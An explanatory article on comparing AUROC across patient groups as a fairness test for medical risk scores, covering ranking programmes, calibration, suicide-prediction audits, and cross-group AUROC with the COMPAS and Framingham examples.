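# Comparing AUROC across patient groups as a fairness test for risk scores that rank patients

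## Ranking patients for scarce care, and what AUROC measures

Comparing AUROC across patient groups is one way to check whether a medical risk score is fair. A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to each patient, and it should be higher for patients more likely to have an outcome such as a heart attack or an emergency admission. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score ranks patients by risk. An auditor computes it separately for each group, such as women and men or Black and White patients, and treats a large difference as a sign that the score works less well for one group.

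Comparing AUROC across groups has most appeal where a hospital or health system uses the score only to rank patients. When there are too few places for everyone, staff sort patients by score and work down the list until the places run out. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, pointed out that most research on fair algorithms had studied yes-or-no decisions, while practitioners often use risk scores to decide who comes first and how much help each person gets.

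### From a score to a list to care

REACH VET, a suicide-prevention programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), uses risk scores to choose which veterans to offer more care. Every month, VA staff run a model over patients' electronic health records to estimate each veteran's probability of suicide. The programme then converts that probability into a percentile within the veteran's own medical facility (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, 2026). The top 0.1% at each facility go on a list, and clinicians review the care of each veteran on it and get in touch to offer more. In June 2021, the lists at seven facilities had between 16 and 46 names each, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

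A high score also gives patients priority in care-management programmes, which provide extra attention to people who might otherwise end up in hospital. Some programmes in the United States have ranked patients by predicted cost. In Scotland, general practitioners plan such care using SPARRA, a score that estimates the chance of an emergency admission within a year for about 80% of the population. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) examines this score. When intensive-care beds or ventilators run short, however, crisis plans usually favour patients who are likely to survive, so a high predicted risk of death lowers a patient's priority.

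Organ waiting lists use both the risk of dying without a transplant and expected survival after one to set priority. OPTN, the US transplant network, ranks adult liver candidates by MELD, a score that reflects their risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list, with the highest scores first. For kidneys, a score called EPTS estimates survival after a transplant, and a lower number means a longer expected life. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, candidates with an EPTS score of 20% or below get priority for the kidneys likely to last longest. Waiting time, tissue matching and other factors then determine the order among them.

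Whether a high risk score raises or lowers a patient's priority matters for fairness, because the same error has opposite effects in the two cases. A score that is too high gets a veteran a phone call he might not have needed, but in a triage scheme that favours likely survivors, it could deny a patient a ventilator.

### Capacity cuts and risk thresholds

A capacity cut is the point on the list where the places run out. The number of places determines it, so nobody has to decide what level of risk deserves help. REACH VET's 0.1% cutoff works like a capacity cut because it fixes how many veterans each facility will contact, whatever their predicted probabilities. A probability high enough for a veteran to be contacted at one facility may therefore be too low at another where a larger share of patients are at high risk.

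Doctors who prescribe statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, use a risk threshold instead. Because the drugs are not scarce, doctors can decide for each patient whether the risk is high enough to make treatment worthwhile. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the current US guideline, published in March 2026. For adults without known cardiovascular disease, the guideline recommends treatment when the predicted 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 5% or more, and calls treatment reasonable from 3% up to 5% after a discussion with the patient. The 3% threshold is based on clinical trials. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, reports that statins have a net benefit at event rates of 3% and above.

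Here the predicted percentage itself matters. If a patient's real risk is 6% and the equation returns 2.5%, the doctor will probably not prescribe, even if the equation has ranked every patient in the country correctly. When capacity sets the cutoff, a patient's position on the list determines whether they get care, and the percentage matters only through its effect on that position.

### The ROC curve

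Patients who have the outcome are called cases, and the rest are non-cases. Nobody knows which patients are cases when the model scores them, so auditors use past patients whose outcomes are on record. The table below lists eight invented patients, three cases and five non-cases, ordered by score.

| Patient | Score | Outcome | Sensitivity if the list stops here | False positive rate if the list stops here | Halved score |
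|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | case | 1/3 | 0/5 | 40% |
| B | 60% | non-case | 1/3 | 1/5 | 30% |
| C | 50% | case | 2/3 | 1/5 | 25% |
| D | 40% | non-case | 2/3 | 2/5 | 20% |
| E | 30% | case | 3/3 | 2/5 | 15% |
| F | 20% | non-case | 3/3 | 3/5 | 10% |
| G | 15% | non-case | 3/3 | 4/5 | 7.5% |
| H | 5% | non-case | 3/3 | 5/5 | 2.5% |

Suppose places go to the patients with the highest scores. Sensitivity is the share of all cases who get a place, and the false positive rate is the share of all non-cases who get one. With three places, patients A, B and C get them, which includes two of the three cases and one of the five non-cases. Each extra place raises one of the two rates and leaves the other unchanged.

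The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, for every point at which the list could stop. A good score produces a curve that climbs steeply at first, because the list reaches most of the cases before it reaches many non-cases. AUROC is the area under this curve.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

A simpler way to get the same number is to pair every case with every non-case and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the case has the higher score. Three cases and five non-cases make 15 pairs. Patient A scores higher than all five non-cases, patient C scores higher than all except B, and patient E scores higher than all except B and D. The case scores higher in 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

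The area under the curve is also 0.80. Each non-case on the list moves the curve right by one fifth, and the curve's height at that point is the share of cases ranked above that patient. Patient B adds a strip one fifth wide and one third high. The strip's area is 1/15, which is the share of the 15 pairs in which a case outranks B. The areas of the five strips add up to 0.80.

In general, write R₁ for the score of a randomly chosen case and R₀ for the score of a randomly chosen non-case. Then

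AUROC = P(R₁ > R₀) + ½ P(R₁ = R₀),

where the last term counts each tie as half a success. If patients B and C had the same score, for instance, the total would be 12.5 out of 15.

An AUROC of 1 means that every case scores higher than every non-case. Ordering patients at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Giving every patient the same score also gives 0.5, because every pair is then a tie. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks non-cases above cases more often than the reverse.

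The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of patients who have the outcome. Adding nine exact copies of every non-case to the table leaves the AUROC at 0.80, although cases now make up 3 patients in 53 instead of 3 in 8. This makes the AUROC convenient for an outcome as rare as suicide.

AUROC also gives every pair the same weight, wherever the two patients stand on the list. Suppose the programme has two places, which now go to A and B. Moving C above B would raise the AUROC to 13/15 and give B's place to C, who is a case. Moving E above D would also raise the AUROC to 13/15, but A and B would keep their places.

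### Discrimination and calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, used here only in the statistical sense of how well a score separates cases from non-cases. Calibration is a different property, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to be cases.

Eight patients are too few to check calibration at each level of risk, but they allow a rough check of the total. The scores in the table add up to 300%, so the model predicts three cases among the eight patients, which matches the three that occurred. The last column halves every score. Halving does not change which patient in a pair has the higher score, so all 15 comparisons come out the same and the AUROC is still 0.80. However, the predictions now add up to only 1.5 cases. A doctor who relied on the halved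 percentages would underestimate the risk by half, while a programme with two places would still choose A and B.

The same holds for any change that keeps the order, if the same change applies to every patient. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) therefore treat discrimination and calibration as fully independent properties and give an extreme example of each without the other. A model that gives every patient the base rate (37.5% in the table) is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate cases from non-cases. A model that gives 51% to every case and 49% to every non-case discriminates perfectly, but its percentages are badly wrong.

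The condition that every score must undergo the same change is easy to overlook. REACH VET converts probabilities into percentiles separately at each facility, so the conversion keeps the order of patients within a facility but not across the country.

Cardiology recently went through something close to the halving in the table. The 2026 guideline replaced an older set of risk formulas, the pooled cohort equations, with PREVENT. Guideline Central says the two have similar discrimination as measured by the C statistic, a form of AUROC that accounts for patients being followed for different lengths of time. But PREVENT tends to give a risk 40% to 50% lower for the same patient profile, and its estimates are better calibrated. The guideline also lowered its thresholds. A 3% threshold on the new equations selects about as many US adults to consider for statins as a 5% threshold on the old ones.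 If the old thresholds had stayed in place, many fewer people would have received a strong recommendation to take statins, and *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* makes this point about patients with HIV.

A programme that took the 200 highest-scoring patients would not have needed a new cutoff. It might have selected some different patients, however, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank individual patients differently.

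### AUROC within a group

The meaning of an AUROC depends on which pairs of patients are compared. Dimambro and colleagues tested whether the text of clinical notes could improve suicide prediction. They compared each veteran who had died by suicide with veterans from the same facility who had the same REACH VET percentile. That percentile does not distinguish the two veterans in a pair, so an AUROC of 0.5 in this study represents what REACH VET already achieves. An AUROC of 0.60 means that the new model gives the higher score to the veteran who died by suicide in 60% of these pairs.

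A fairness audit calculates a within-group AUROC for each group, counting only pairs in which both patients belong to that group. The AUROC gap is the difference between two groups' within-group AUROCs. Suppose that A, B, E and H in the table belong to one group and C, D, F and G to another. The first group has four pairs of a case and a non-case, three of them in the right order, so its within-group AUROC is 0.75. The second group has three such pairs, all in the right order, so its AUROC is 1. The gap is therefore 0.25. This calculation uses seven of the original 15 pairs and excludes the eight that contain one patient from each group.

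Real gaps are usually smaller than that. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, applied the new equations to 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the C statistic was 0.83 among Asian patients, 0.80 among Hispanic patients, 0.79 among White patients and 0.77 among Black patients. The gap between Asian and Black patients is 0.06, which means the equations put about six more pairs in every hundred in the right order among Asian patients. Calibration also differed between these two groups, as the equations tended to predict too much disease for Asian patients and too little for Black patients.

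## The argument for comparing AUROC across groups

The gap of 0.06 between Asian and Black patients in Northern California does not by itself show that the PREVENT equations are unfair. For a programme that ranks patients, the argument that such a gap is unfair runs as follows:

1. The programme gives out its places by order of score alone.
2. AUROC measures how well a score orders cases above non-cases, and nobody has to choose a cutoff to calculate it.
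3. If a score orders one group's cases poorly, more of them fall below the capacity cut and the programme passes them over.
4. A lower within-group AUROC therefore marks a disadvantage for that group.

### Order, cutoffs and missed cases

Few programmes select patients by rank alone. REACH VET adds a clinician's review, and kidney allocation adds waiting time and other factors. But clinicians review only the patients who rank high enough, so rank still determines whom they consider. The premise that rank determines care fails where the predicted percentage itself triggers treatment, as with statins. An auditor of a statin equation needs to check calibration first.

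AUROC avoids the choice of a cutoff by covering every possible one, including many that no programme would use. For a clinic with room for 5% of its patients, how the score orders the bottom half matters little. Petersen and colleagues accept that a partial AUC, which covers only a chosen range of cutoffs, will suit some applications better. They also defend using the whole range, because the cutoff may be unknown when the auditor tests the score, or may change afterwards. Cutoffs set by capacity often change. If a hospital hires two more nurses, it can move its cutoff further down the list, and an audit tied to the old cutoff is then out of date.

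The third premise is the weakest. AUROC averages over the whole list, so a group could have a low AUROC because the score orders its low-risk patients poorly, yet lose nothing because the score works very well near the top, where patients get places in the programme. This can happen only if the two groups' ROC curves cross. If one group's curve is lower everywhere, a programme that flags the same share of non-cases in both groups will catch a smaller share of that group's cases, whatever share of non-cases it flags.

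### What a gap costs

A simple model gives an idea of how many fewer. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) among both cases and non-cases, with the same spread, and that the average case scores *d* standard deviations higher than the average non-case. The difference between a random case's score and a random non-case's score then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

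AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.80 requires *d* = 1.19, and an AUROC of 0.60 requires *d* = 0.36.

Now suppose that the programme flags 10% of the non-cases in each group. The cutoff must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the average non-case, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The share of cases above the cutoff is

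sensitivity = Φ(*d* − 1.28).

The programme finds Φ(−0.09), or about 46%, of cases in the first group and Φ(−0.92), or about 18%, in the second, while flagging non-cases at the same rate in both.

| AUROC | *d* | Share of cases caught when the programme flags 10% of non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 70% |

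The same gap in AUROC means more missed cases when both AUROCs are high than when both are middling. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, warn that a difference between 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from one between 0.70 and 0.60. In this model, lowering a group's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 means catching about 24 fewer of its cases in every 100, while lowering it from 0.70 to 0.60 means catching about 12 fewer. Smaller gaps matter too. If a programme ranked patients with PREVENT, the Northern California AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77 would correspond to catching about 53% of cases among Asian patients and 41% among Black patients.

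These figures are only a guide. Real scores rarely fit the assumptions behind them, and a programme that uses a shared list may not flag 10% of non-cases in each group.

### Is a lower AUROC a disadvantage?

A group with an AUROC of 0.60 still does better than it would in a lottery, which would catch only 10% of its cases. One could say the score harms nobody and helps some groups more than others.

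Petersen and colleagues would still call such a score unfair. They argue that the purpose of a risk score is to predict people's true risk as accurately as possible. If we judge the score apart from any decision people make with it, its fairness can depend only on how well it predicts risk for each group. A fair score therefore has similar "epistemic value" for all groups, meaning it is about equally informative for each. They divide this into two requirements, similar calibration and similar discrimination, and choose AUROC as their main measure of discrimination. They choose it partly for technical reasons. Group size does not bias AUROC, and the base rate affects it very little, so an auditor can compare groups that differ in size and base rate.

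A more practical answer is that patients on a shared list compete for places. Petersen and colleagues trained a model to predict diagnoses of major depression from demographic information in a national registry, and found AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.75 in different groups. People in the groups with higher AUROCs tended to get more extreme scores, so the model selected them earlier. When a score contains little information about risk within a group, the group's members tend to bunch in the middle of the list, while the places go to people at the top. Petersen and colleagues note that ranking people directly by an equally informative score can still be unfair, so they treat equal AUROC as a requirement for the score, not a guarantee that the list is fair.

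AUROC can differ between groups even when the model is sound, because true risk may vary less within one group. The programme still misses more of that group's cases, but a better model may not fix that.

### Evidence from suicide-risk models

The clearest evidence of large gaps comes from models that predict suicide. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Yates Coley and colleagues used data from nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven US health systems to build and test two models that predict whether a patient will die by suicide within 90 days of a visit. One used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the other a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained both on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUROCs, most of them from Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial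 Health Disparities* (2021), and the number of visits in the whole dataset that preceded a suicide.

| Patients' recorded race or ethnicity | Visits with a suicide in the next 90 days | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 392 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| White | 2,134 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Black | 65 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 0.640 | 0.676 |
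| American Indian and Alaska Native | 21 | 0.599 | 0.642 |

The gap between White patients and American Indian and Alaska Native patients is about as large as the one in the worked example, and its consequences are similarly large. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk in one of the models included nearly half of the suicides among White patients but only about 7% of those among American Indian, Alaska Native and Black patients. The AUROC of 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is very uncertain because it is based on only 21 visits (95% confidence interval 0.513 to 0.686), but even the top of that range is far below the figure for White patients.

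The result for Black patients is more puzzling. Their AUROC in the logistic regression model was only 0.05 below that of White patients. Yet the 10% of visits with the highest scores included 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients and 10% among Black patients. The formula above would predict about 42% for an AUROC of 0.775. It is much closer for patients with no recorded race, predicting 22% where Coley and colleagues found 27.5%. Small numbers may explain some of the discrepancy, since the confidence interval for Black patients runs from 0% to 23%. Another likely reason is that all patients shared one cutoff. Suicide was much rarer after visits by Black patients than by White patients, so Black patients' scores were probably lower overall and few of their visits reached the top 10%, whether or not a suicide followed. An AUROC gap would not reveal this, because each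 group's AUROC only compares visits within that group.

Models that predict suicide attempts have done better. Kaiser Permanente researchers found no racial or ethnic disparities when they audited the attempt model Kaiser used in Washington. Healio (2023) reported on a study by Papini and colleagues of 254,777 patients in Northern California, in which an attempt model had an AUROC of 0.85 overall, with little variation between racial and ethnic groups. When the model flagged 5% of visits not followed by an attempt, the share of attempts it caught did vary between groups, with a low of 28%. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) compared simple and complex models of suicide risk. In their study, an established model with about 100 predictors had AUROCs between 0.830 and 0.861 across known racial and ethnic groups.

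One plausible reason for the better results is that attempts are far more common than deaths. In Shortreed and colleagues' data, a suicide attempt followed 0.65% of mental health specialty visits within 90 days, and a suicide death followed 0.023%. Developers therefore have many more attempts than deaths to learn from in each group, and auditors have many more to test on. Shortreed and colleagues had too few suicide deaths to calculate confidence intervals for American Indian, Black or Pacific Islander patients.

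### The same patients under different models

In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024), Haroz, Rebman and colleagues provide evidence against one possible explanation of Coley's results, that suicide is harder to predict among American Indian patients. They tested two published models at an Indian Health Service unit in the Southwest, in a project that the White Mountain Apache Tribe approved. About 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. One model came from the Mental Health Research Network (MHRN), a research group that spans several US health systems, and the other from Vanderbilt University. American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for about 1% of the visits in MHRN's own validation data, and none were reported in Vanderbilt's.

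For suicide attempts within 90 days, the MHRN model had an AUROC of 0.81 and the Vanderbilt model 0.68. The unit's existing screening reached 0.66, even when it included recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The tenth of visits that the MHRN model ranked as highest risk contained 51% of the visits that preceded an attempt, compared with 20% for the Vanderbilt model. The formula predicts 48% and 27%, which is close for the MHRN model but too high for the Vanderbilt model.

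Haroz and colleagues suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because it relied more on counts of administrative and billing codes, which vary with local practice. Age was its most important predictor at Vanderbilt but ranked 12th here, and body mass index fell from 3rd to 810th.

A model built for the same Indian Health Service site has since reached an AUROC of 0.83, slightly better than the imported MHRN model. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 26,896 emergency department visits. At a threshold meant to flag the 5% of visits with the highest risk, the model flagged 42.9% of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt or death, compared with 17.8% for a four-question screening tool. Part of that difference arose because the model flagged more visits overall (a little under 5%, compared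 with 3% for the screening tool).

A hospital cannot assume, however, that a score will rank a group as well or as badly as it did elsewhere. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, ran the published MHRN models on more than 750,000 visits at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, where White patients made about 85% of the visits. The AUROC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health clinics. MHRN's primary care model therefore ranked American Indian patients in one health system better than it ranked mostly White patients in another. Not every score shows a gap between groups. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients With Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Who Received Opioids* (2026) reports comparable C statistics for Black and White patients.

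### Equal performance or a minimum for everyone

Matos and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and found 63 different fairness metrics, only 19 of them designed for health care. They recommend AUROC parity, meaning equal AUROCs across groups, for measuring disparities in discrimination, provided that auditors also compare calibration. They make similar recommendations for only two other metrics. One compares how often a model flags each group after accounting for legitimate differences such as other illnesses, and the other weighs the benefits and harms of the decisions that follow. They advise against a different metric, cross-group AUROC, for now because it has not been validated enough.

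One of their examples is an audit of Epic's deterioration index, a score that warns hospital staff when a patient may soon get much worse. The auditors divided each group's AUROC by that of a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups but 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity, a group similar to the patients with no recorded race in Coley's study.

Someone can recommend measuring AUROC parity without recommending that developers make the AUROCs equal. Suppose each of the two groups in the worked example has 100 cases and 1,000 non-cases. A developer could close the gap by adding random noise to the better-served group's scores until its AUROC also fell to 0.60. The programme would then find 18 of that group's cases instead of 46, and still only 18 in the other group. This would free 28 places, but giving them all to the other group would reach only about four more of its cases,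 because most of the patients next in line on a poorly ordered list are non-cases.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Few developers would add noise on purpose, but they can easily level down in milder ways without meaning to. Coley told Psychiatric News that health systems should pause before implementing a model that performs poorly for some groups. Pausing protects patients the model would overlook, but it also denies everyone else whatever help the model would have given them.

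For such reasons, Matos and colleagues prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to parity "at all costs". It is hard to decide where to set that minimum. Current practice is one possible benchmark. At the Indian Health Service unit, a score would have had little to offer unless it beat the existing screening's AUROC of 0.66, which the Vanderbilt model barely did. A minimum of 0.70 would have ruled out both of Coley's models for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and for those with no recorded race. But a minimum AUROC can miss the same things that an AUROC gap misses. The 0.70 minimum would have passed both models for Black patients, even though the top tenth of the list included very few of their suicides.

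A minimum also leaves open what to do about inequality above it. Matos and colleagues point out that a disparity may still be a problem when every group benefits, because the groups that gain least at first may be the first to lose out as a model ages. They cite a model that predicted pneumonia after surgery at VA hospitals. Its accuracy declined more over time for Black patients than for White patients. It therefore seems sensible to use a minimum to decide whether a score is good enough for a group and the gap to decide where improvement is most urgent, though neither is a reason to make the score worse for anyone.

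### Training for equal AUROC

Developers can also try to close the gap while they train the model. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so the largest group has the most influence. Coley gives this as a reason why accuracy for White patients eclipses accuracy for smaller groups. One alternative is to add a penalty and minimise

average error + λ × |AUROC₁ − AUROC₂|,

where AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ belong to the two groups and λ sets how much the gap counts. Because AUROC changes in jumps as pairs swap places, training has to use a smooth approximation that depends on how far each case scores above each non-case.

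The penalty shrinks just as much when the better AUROC falls as when the worse one rises. A model that gives every patient the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups and therefore no penalty. A second approach avoids this problem by trying to raise the lowest group AUROC. It does not reward making the model worse for the better-served group, but it does not prevent that either. It can also lead a developer to respond to noise if the lowest AUROC comes from a group with only a handful of cases.

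Stephen Pfohl and colleagues did much of the early work on methods of this kind in medicine. In one study, which Matos and colleagues describe, they trained a cardiovascular risk model on the records of more than 250,000 patients. They used an adversarial method, in which a second model is typically trained to predict each patient's group from the score, and the first is trained to make that prediction difficult. The method brought the scores of men and women who had the outcome much closer together, but it had almost no effect on differences by race. In *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction* (2021), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah found that penalising differences between groups' predictions worsened performance within groups on nearly every measure. A year later, Pfohl and colleagues compared methods for improving results for the worst-served group.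 With few exceptions, none did better for each group than ordinary training on all the data.

Adding more data, the obvious alternative, does not reliably help. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on intensive-care patients from one US hospital and then added patients from another, repeating this across 12 hospitals. At one of them, extra data from any other hospital made predictions more accurate for White and Black patients and less accurate for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Adding data from the hospital with the most patients from a given group did not reliably help that group. The best results came from combining extra data with recalibration. However, Tan and colleagues mainly measured accuracy at a cutoff, and recalibration leaves the order of patients almost unchanged, so the improvement from recalibration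 would do little for AUROC within a group.

Better information about each patient looks more promising. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models with social determinants and NLP* (2025) describes a cohort of veterans that was 92% men. With administrative data alone, an older type of model had an AUROC of 0.566 for men and 0.494 for women, which is no better than chance. Adding information about patients' social circumstances raised these to 0.592 and 0.525. Switching to a newer type of model, without the social information, raised them to 0.616 and 0.556. Both changes narrowed the gap by raising the AUROC more for women than for men. But an AUROC of 0.556 would still leave most of the women at risk far down any short list, and a hospital that looked only at the gap could mistake this for success.

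## Order within a group and order between groups

In the table of eight patients, patient C's group has an AUROC of 1 and the other group has 0.75, so an auditor who compared the two would conclude that the score served C's group better. Yet a programme with two places gives both to the other group, one to A, who is a case, and one to B, who is not. C is also a case but gets no place because B ranks higher. Within-group AUROC does not count the pair of B and C because they belong to different groups.

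### Raising every score in one group

What happened in the eight-patient example can happen in groups of any size. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and have the same base rate. In each group, the scores of cases and non-cases follow separate bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 1.19 for cases and 0 for non-cases, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 in each group.

Now add 1 to every score in group B. Any two patients in group B keep their order, so both AUROCs are still 0.80 and the AUROC gap is still zero. Between the groups, however, the average case in group A (1.19) now scores only slightly higher than the average non-case in group B (1):

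P(A case above B non-case) = Φ((1.19 − 1) / √2) ≈ 0.55

P(B case above A non-case) = Φ((2.19 − 0) / √2) ≈ 0.94

Both chances were 0.80 before the change. To see how the change affects a shared list, we can assume that each group has 100 cases and 1,000 non-cases and that the programme has 292 places.

| | Places for group A | A cases found | Places for group B | B cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
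| Original scores | 146 | 46 | 146 | 46 |
| After adding 1 to group B's scores | 51 | 23 | 241 | 61 |

Group A loses almost two thirds of its places, and the programme finds half as many cases in that group as before. Group B gains places, but most of them go to non-cases, so the programme finds 84 cases in total instead of 92.

A single term in a statistical model can produce a shift like this. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to predict death among 7,874 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or over. They measured order with the C statistic, here the chance that the person who dies sooner has the higher score. When the model included sex, it ranked a man who died sooner above a woman who lived longer in 80% of such pairs, but it ranked a woman who died sooner above a man who lived longer in only 43%, below the 50% expected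 by chance. Without sex in the model, the figures were 64% and 63%. The C statistic within each sex was the same in both models, 0.60 among men and 0.67 among women, so an auditor who checked only those figures could not have told the models apart.

Leaving sex out of the model does not always remove the imbalance. When Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues artificially raised one blood measurement and lowered another for every woman in the data, the model without sex produced much the same imbalance, 77% against 46%, because the blood measurements now indicated sex.

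### Cross-group AUROC

Kallus and Zhou proposed a measure for these pairs in 2019, which they called xAUC. For a case from group *a* and a non-case from group *b*,

xAUC(*a*, *b*) = P(R₁ᵃ > R₀ᵇ) + ½ P(R₁ᵃ = R₀ᵇ),

where R₁ᵃ is the score of a random case in group *a* and R₀ᵇ is the score of a random non-case in group *b*. The order of the letters matters. In the shifted example, xAUC(A, B) is 0.55 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.94. If a high score brings help, a low xAUC(A, B) means that group A's cases often rank below people in group B who do not need the place. If a high score counts against a patient, as in triage that favours likely survivors, the advantage runs the other way.

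When both patients come from the same group, xAUC is simply the within-group AUROC. The AUROC for the whole population is a weighted average of all these terms:

AUROC = Σ *p*ₐ *q*_b xAUC(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every combination of groups, *p*ₐ is the share of all cases who belong to group *a*, and *q*_b is the share of all non-cases who belong to group *b*. The eight patients show where the weights come from, since each weight is just a share of the 15 pairs.

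| Group of the case | Group of the non-case | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A's | Patient A's | 4 | 3 |
| Patient C's | Patient C's | 3 | 3 |
| Patient A's | Patient C's | 6 | 5 |
| Patient C's | Patient A's | 2 | 1 |
| All | All | 15 | 12 |

In the shifted example, all four weights are ¼, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The drop is small, even though who gets a place changes a lot, because the gain in one between-group comparison offsets much of the loss in the other.

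When a group is small, its within-group AUROC covers only a small share of the pairs that involve its members. If a group supplies 5% of the cases and 5% of the non-cases, about 9.75% of all case–non-case pairs contain at least one of its members, but only 0.25% contain two. The within-group AUROC is calculated from that 0.25%, which is about one in 39 of the pairs that involve the group.

Kallus and Zhou show that the two xAUCs can also differ when average scores are equal but one group's scores are more spread out. For example, if only the variances in group B change from the original, unshifted example, to 1.5 for cases and 0.5 for non-cases, both within-group AUROCs are still 0.80, but xAUC(A, B) is 0.83 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.77.

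The AUROC gap does show the difference between groups in one situation, when cases in both groups have the same distribution of scores. A case from group A is then as likely to outrank a non-case from group B as a case from group B is, so xAUC(A, B) equals group B's AUROC. Likewise, xAUC(B, A) equals group A's AUROC, and the difference between the xAUCs is the AUROC gap with its sign reversed. Auditors rarely know in advance that cases in different groups score alike, and they have to compare scores across groups anyway to find out.

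### COMPAS and the Framingham study

Kallus and Zhou's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score's errors fell unequally on Black and White defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was fair, partly because its AUROC was about the same for both groups.

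To examine this argument, Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on data about 6,167 people with COMPAS scores, because the published scores only divide people into ten bands. Their model gave high scores to people likely to stay out of trouble, so a "case" is someone who did not reoffend within two years and a "non-case" is someone who committed a violent offence. The within-group AUROC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White defendants, so by Northpointe's test the model was slightly better for Black defendants. But Black cases outranked White non-cases in only 60% of pairs, while White cases outranked Black non-cases in 81%.

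A second model, trained directly on pairs, gave almost the same figures, so the disparity did not depend on the type of model. The errors were also concentrated on certain people. Kallus and Zhou found 15 White reoffenders ranked as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

They also used data from the Framingham study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town, to build a model that estimated the 10-year risk of coronary heart disease in 4,658 people from seven predictors. The AUROC gap between men and women was zero to three decimal places, but men with the disease outranked women without it more often than women with the disease outranked men without it. The table compares these results with two from Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, who studied stroke in three large US cohorts and applied PREVENT to about 20,000 patients. Their figures are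 C statistics, which treat the person who has the event sooner as the case.

| Outcome | Groups *a* and *b* | Within *a* | Within *b* | Case from *a*, non-case from *b* | Case from *b*, non-case from *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reoffending (COMPAS data) | Black and White | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| Coronary heart disease (Framingham) | Men and women | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 |
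| Stroke | Black and White | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Cardiovascular disease (PREVENT) | Men and women | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

In three of the four rows, the group with the lower within-group figure has the higher cross-group figure. PREVENT orders women much better than men, but on a list that mixed the sexes, women who had an event first would rank below men more often than men who had an event first would rank below women.

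### Adjusting the scores

An auditor who finds unequal xAUCs can make them equal without retraining the model by raising the scores of the disadvantaged group. Kallus and Zhou did this with an S-shaped curve that keeps the order of people within the group, so neither within-group AUROC changes. In the COMPAS data, the curve raised a Black defendant's score from 0.50 to about 0.59 and from 0.80 to about 0.85. After this adjustment, the two xAUCs were 0.724 and 0.716.

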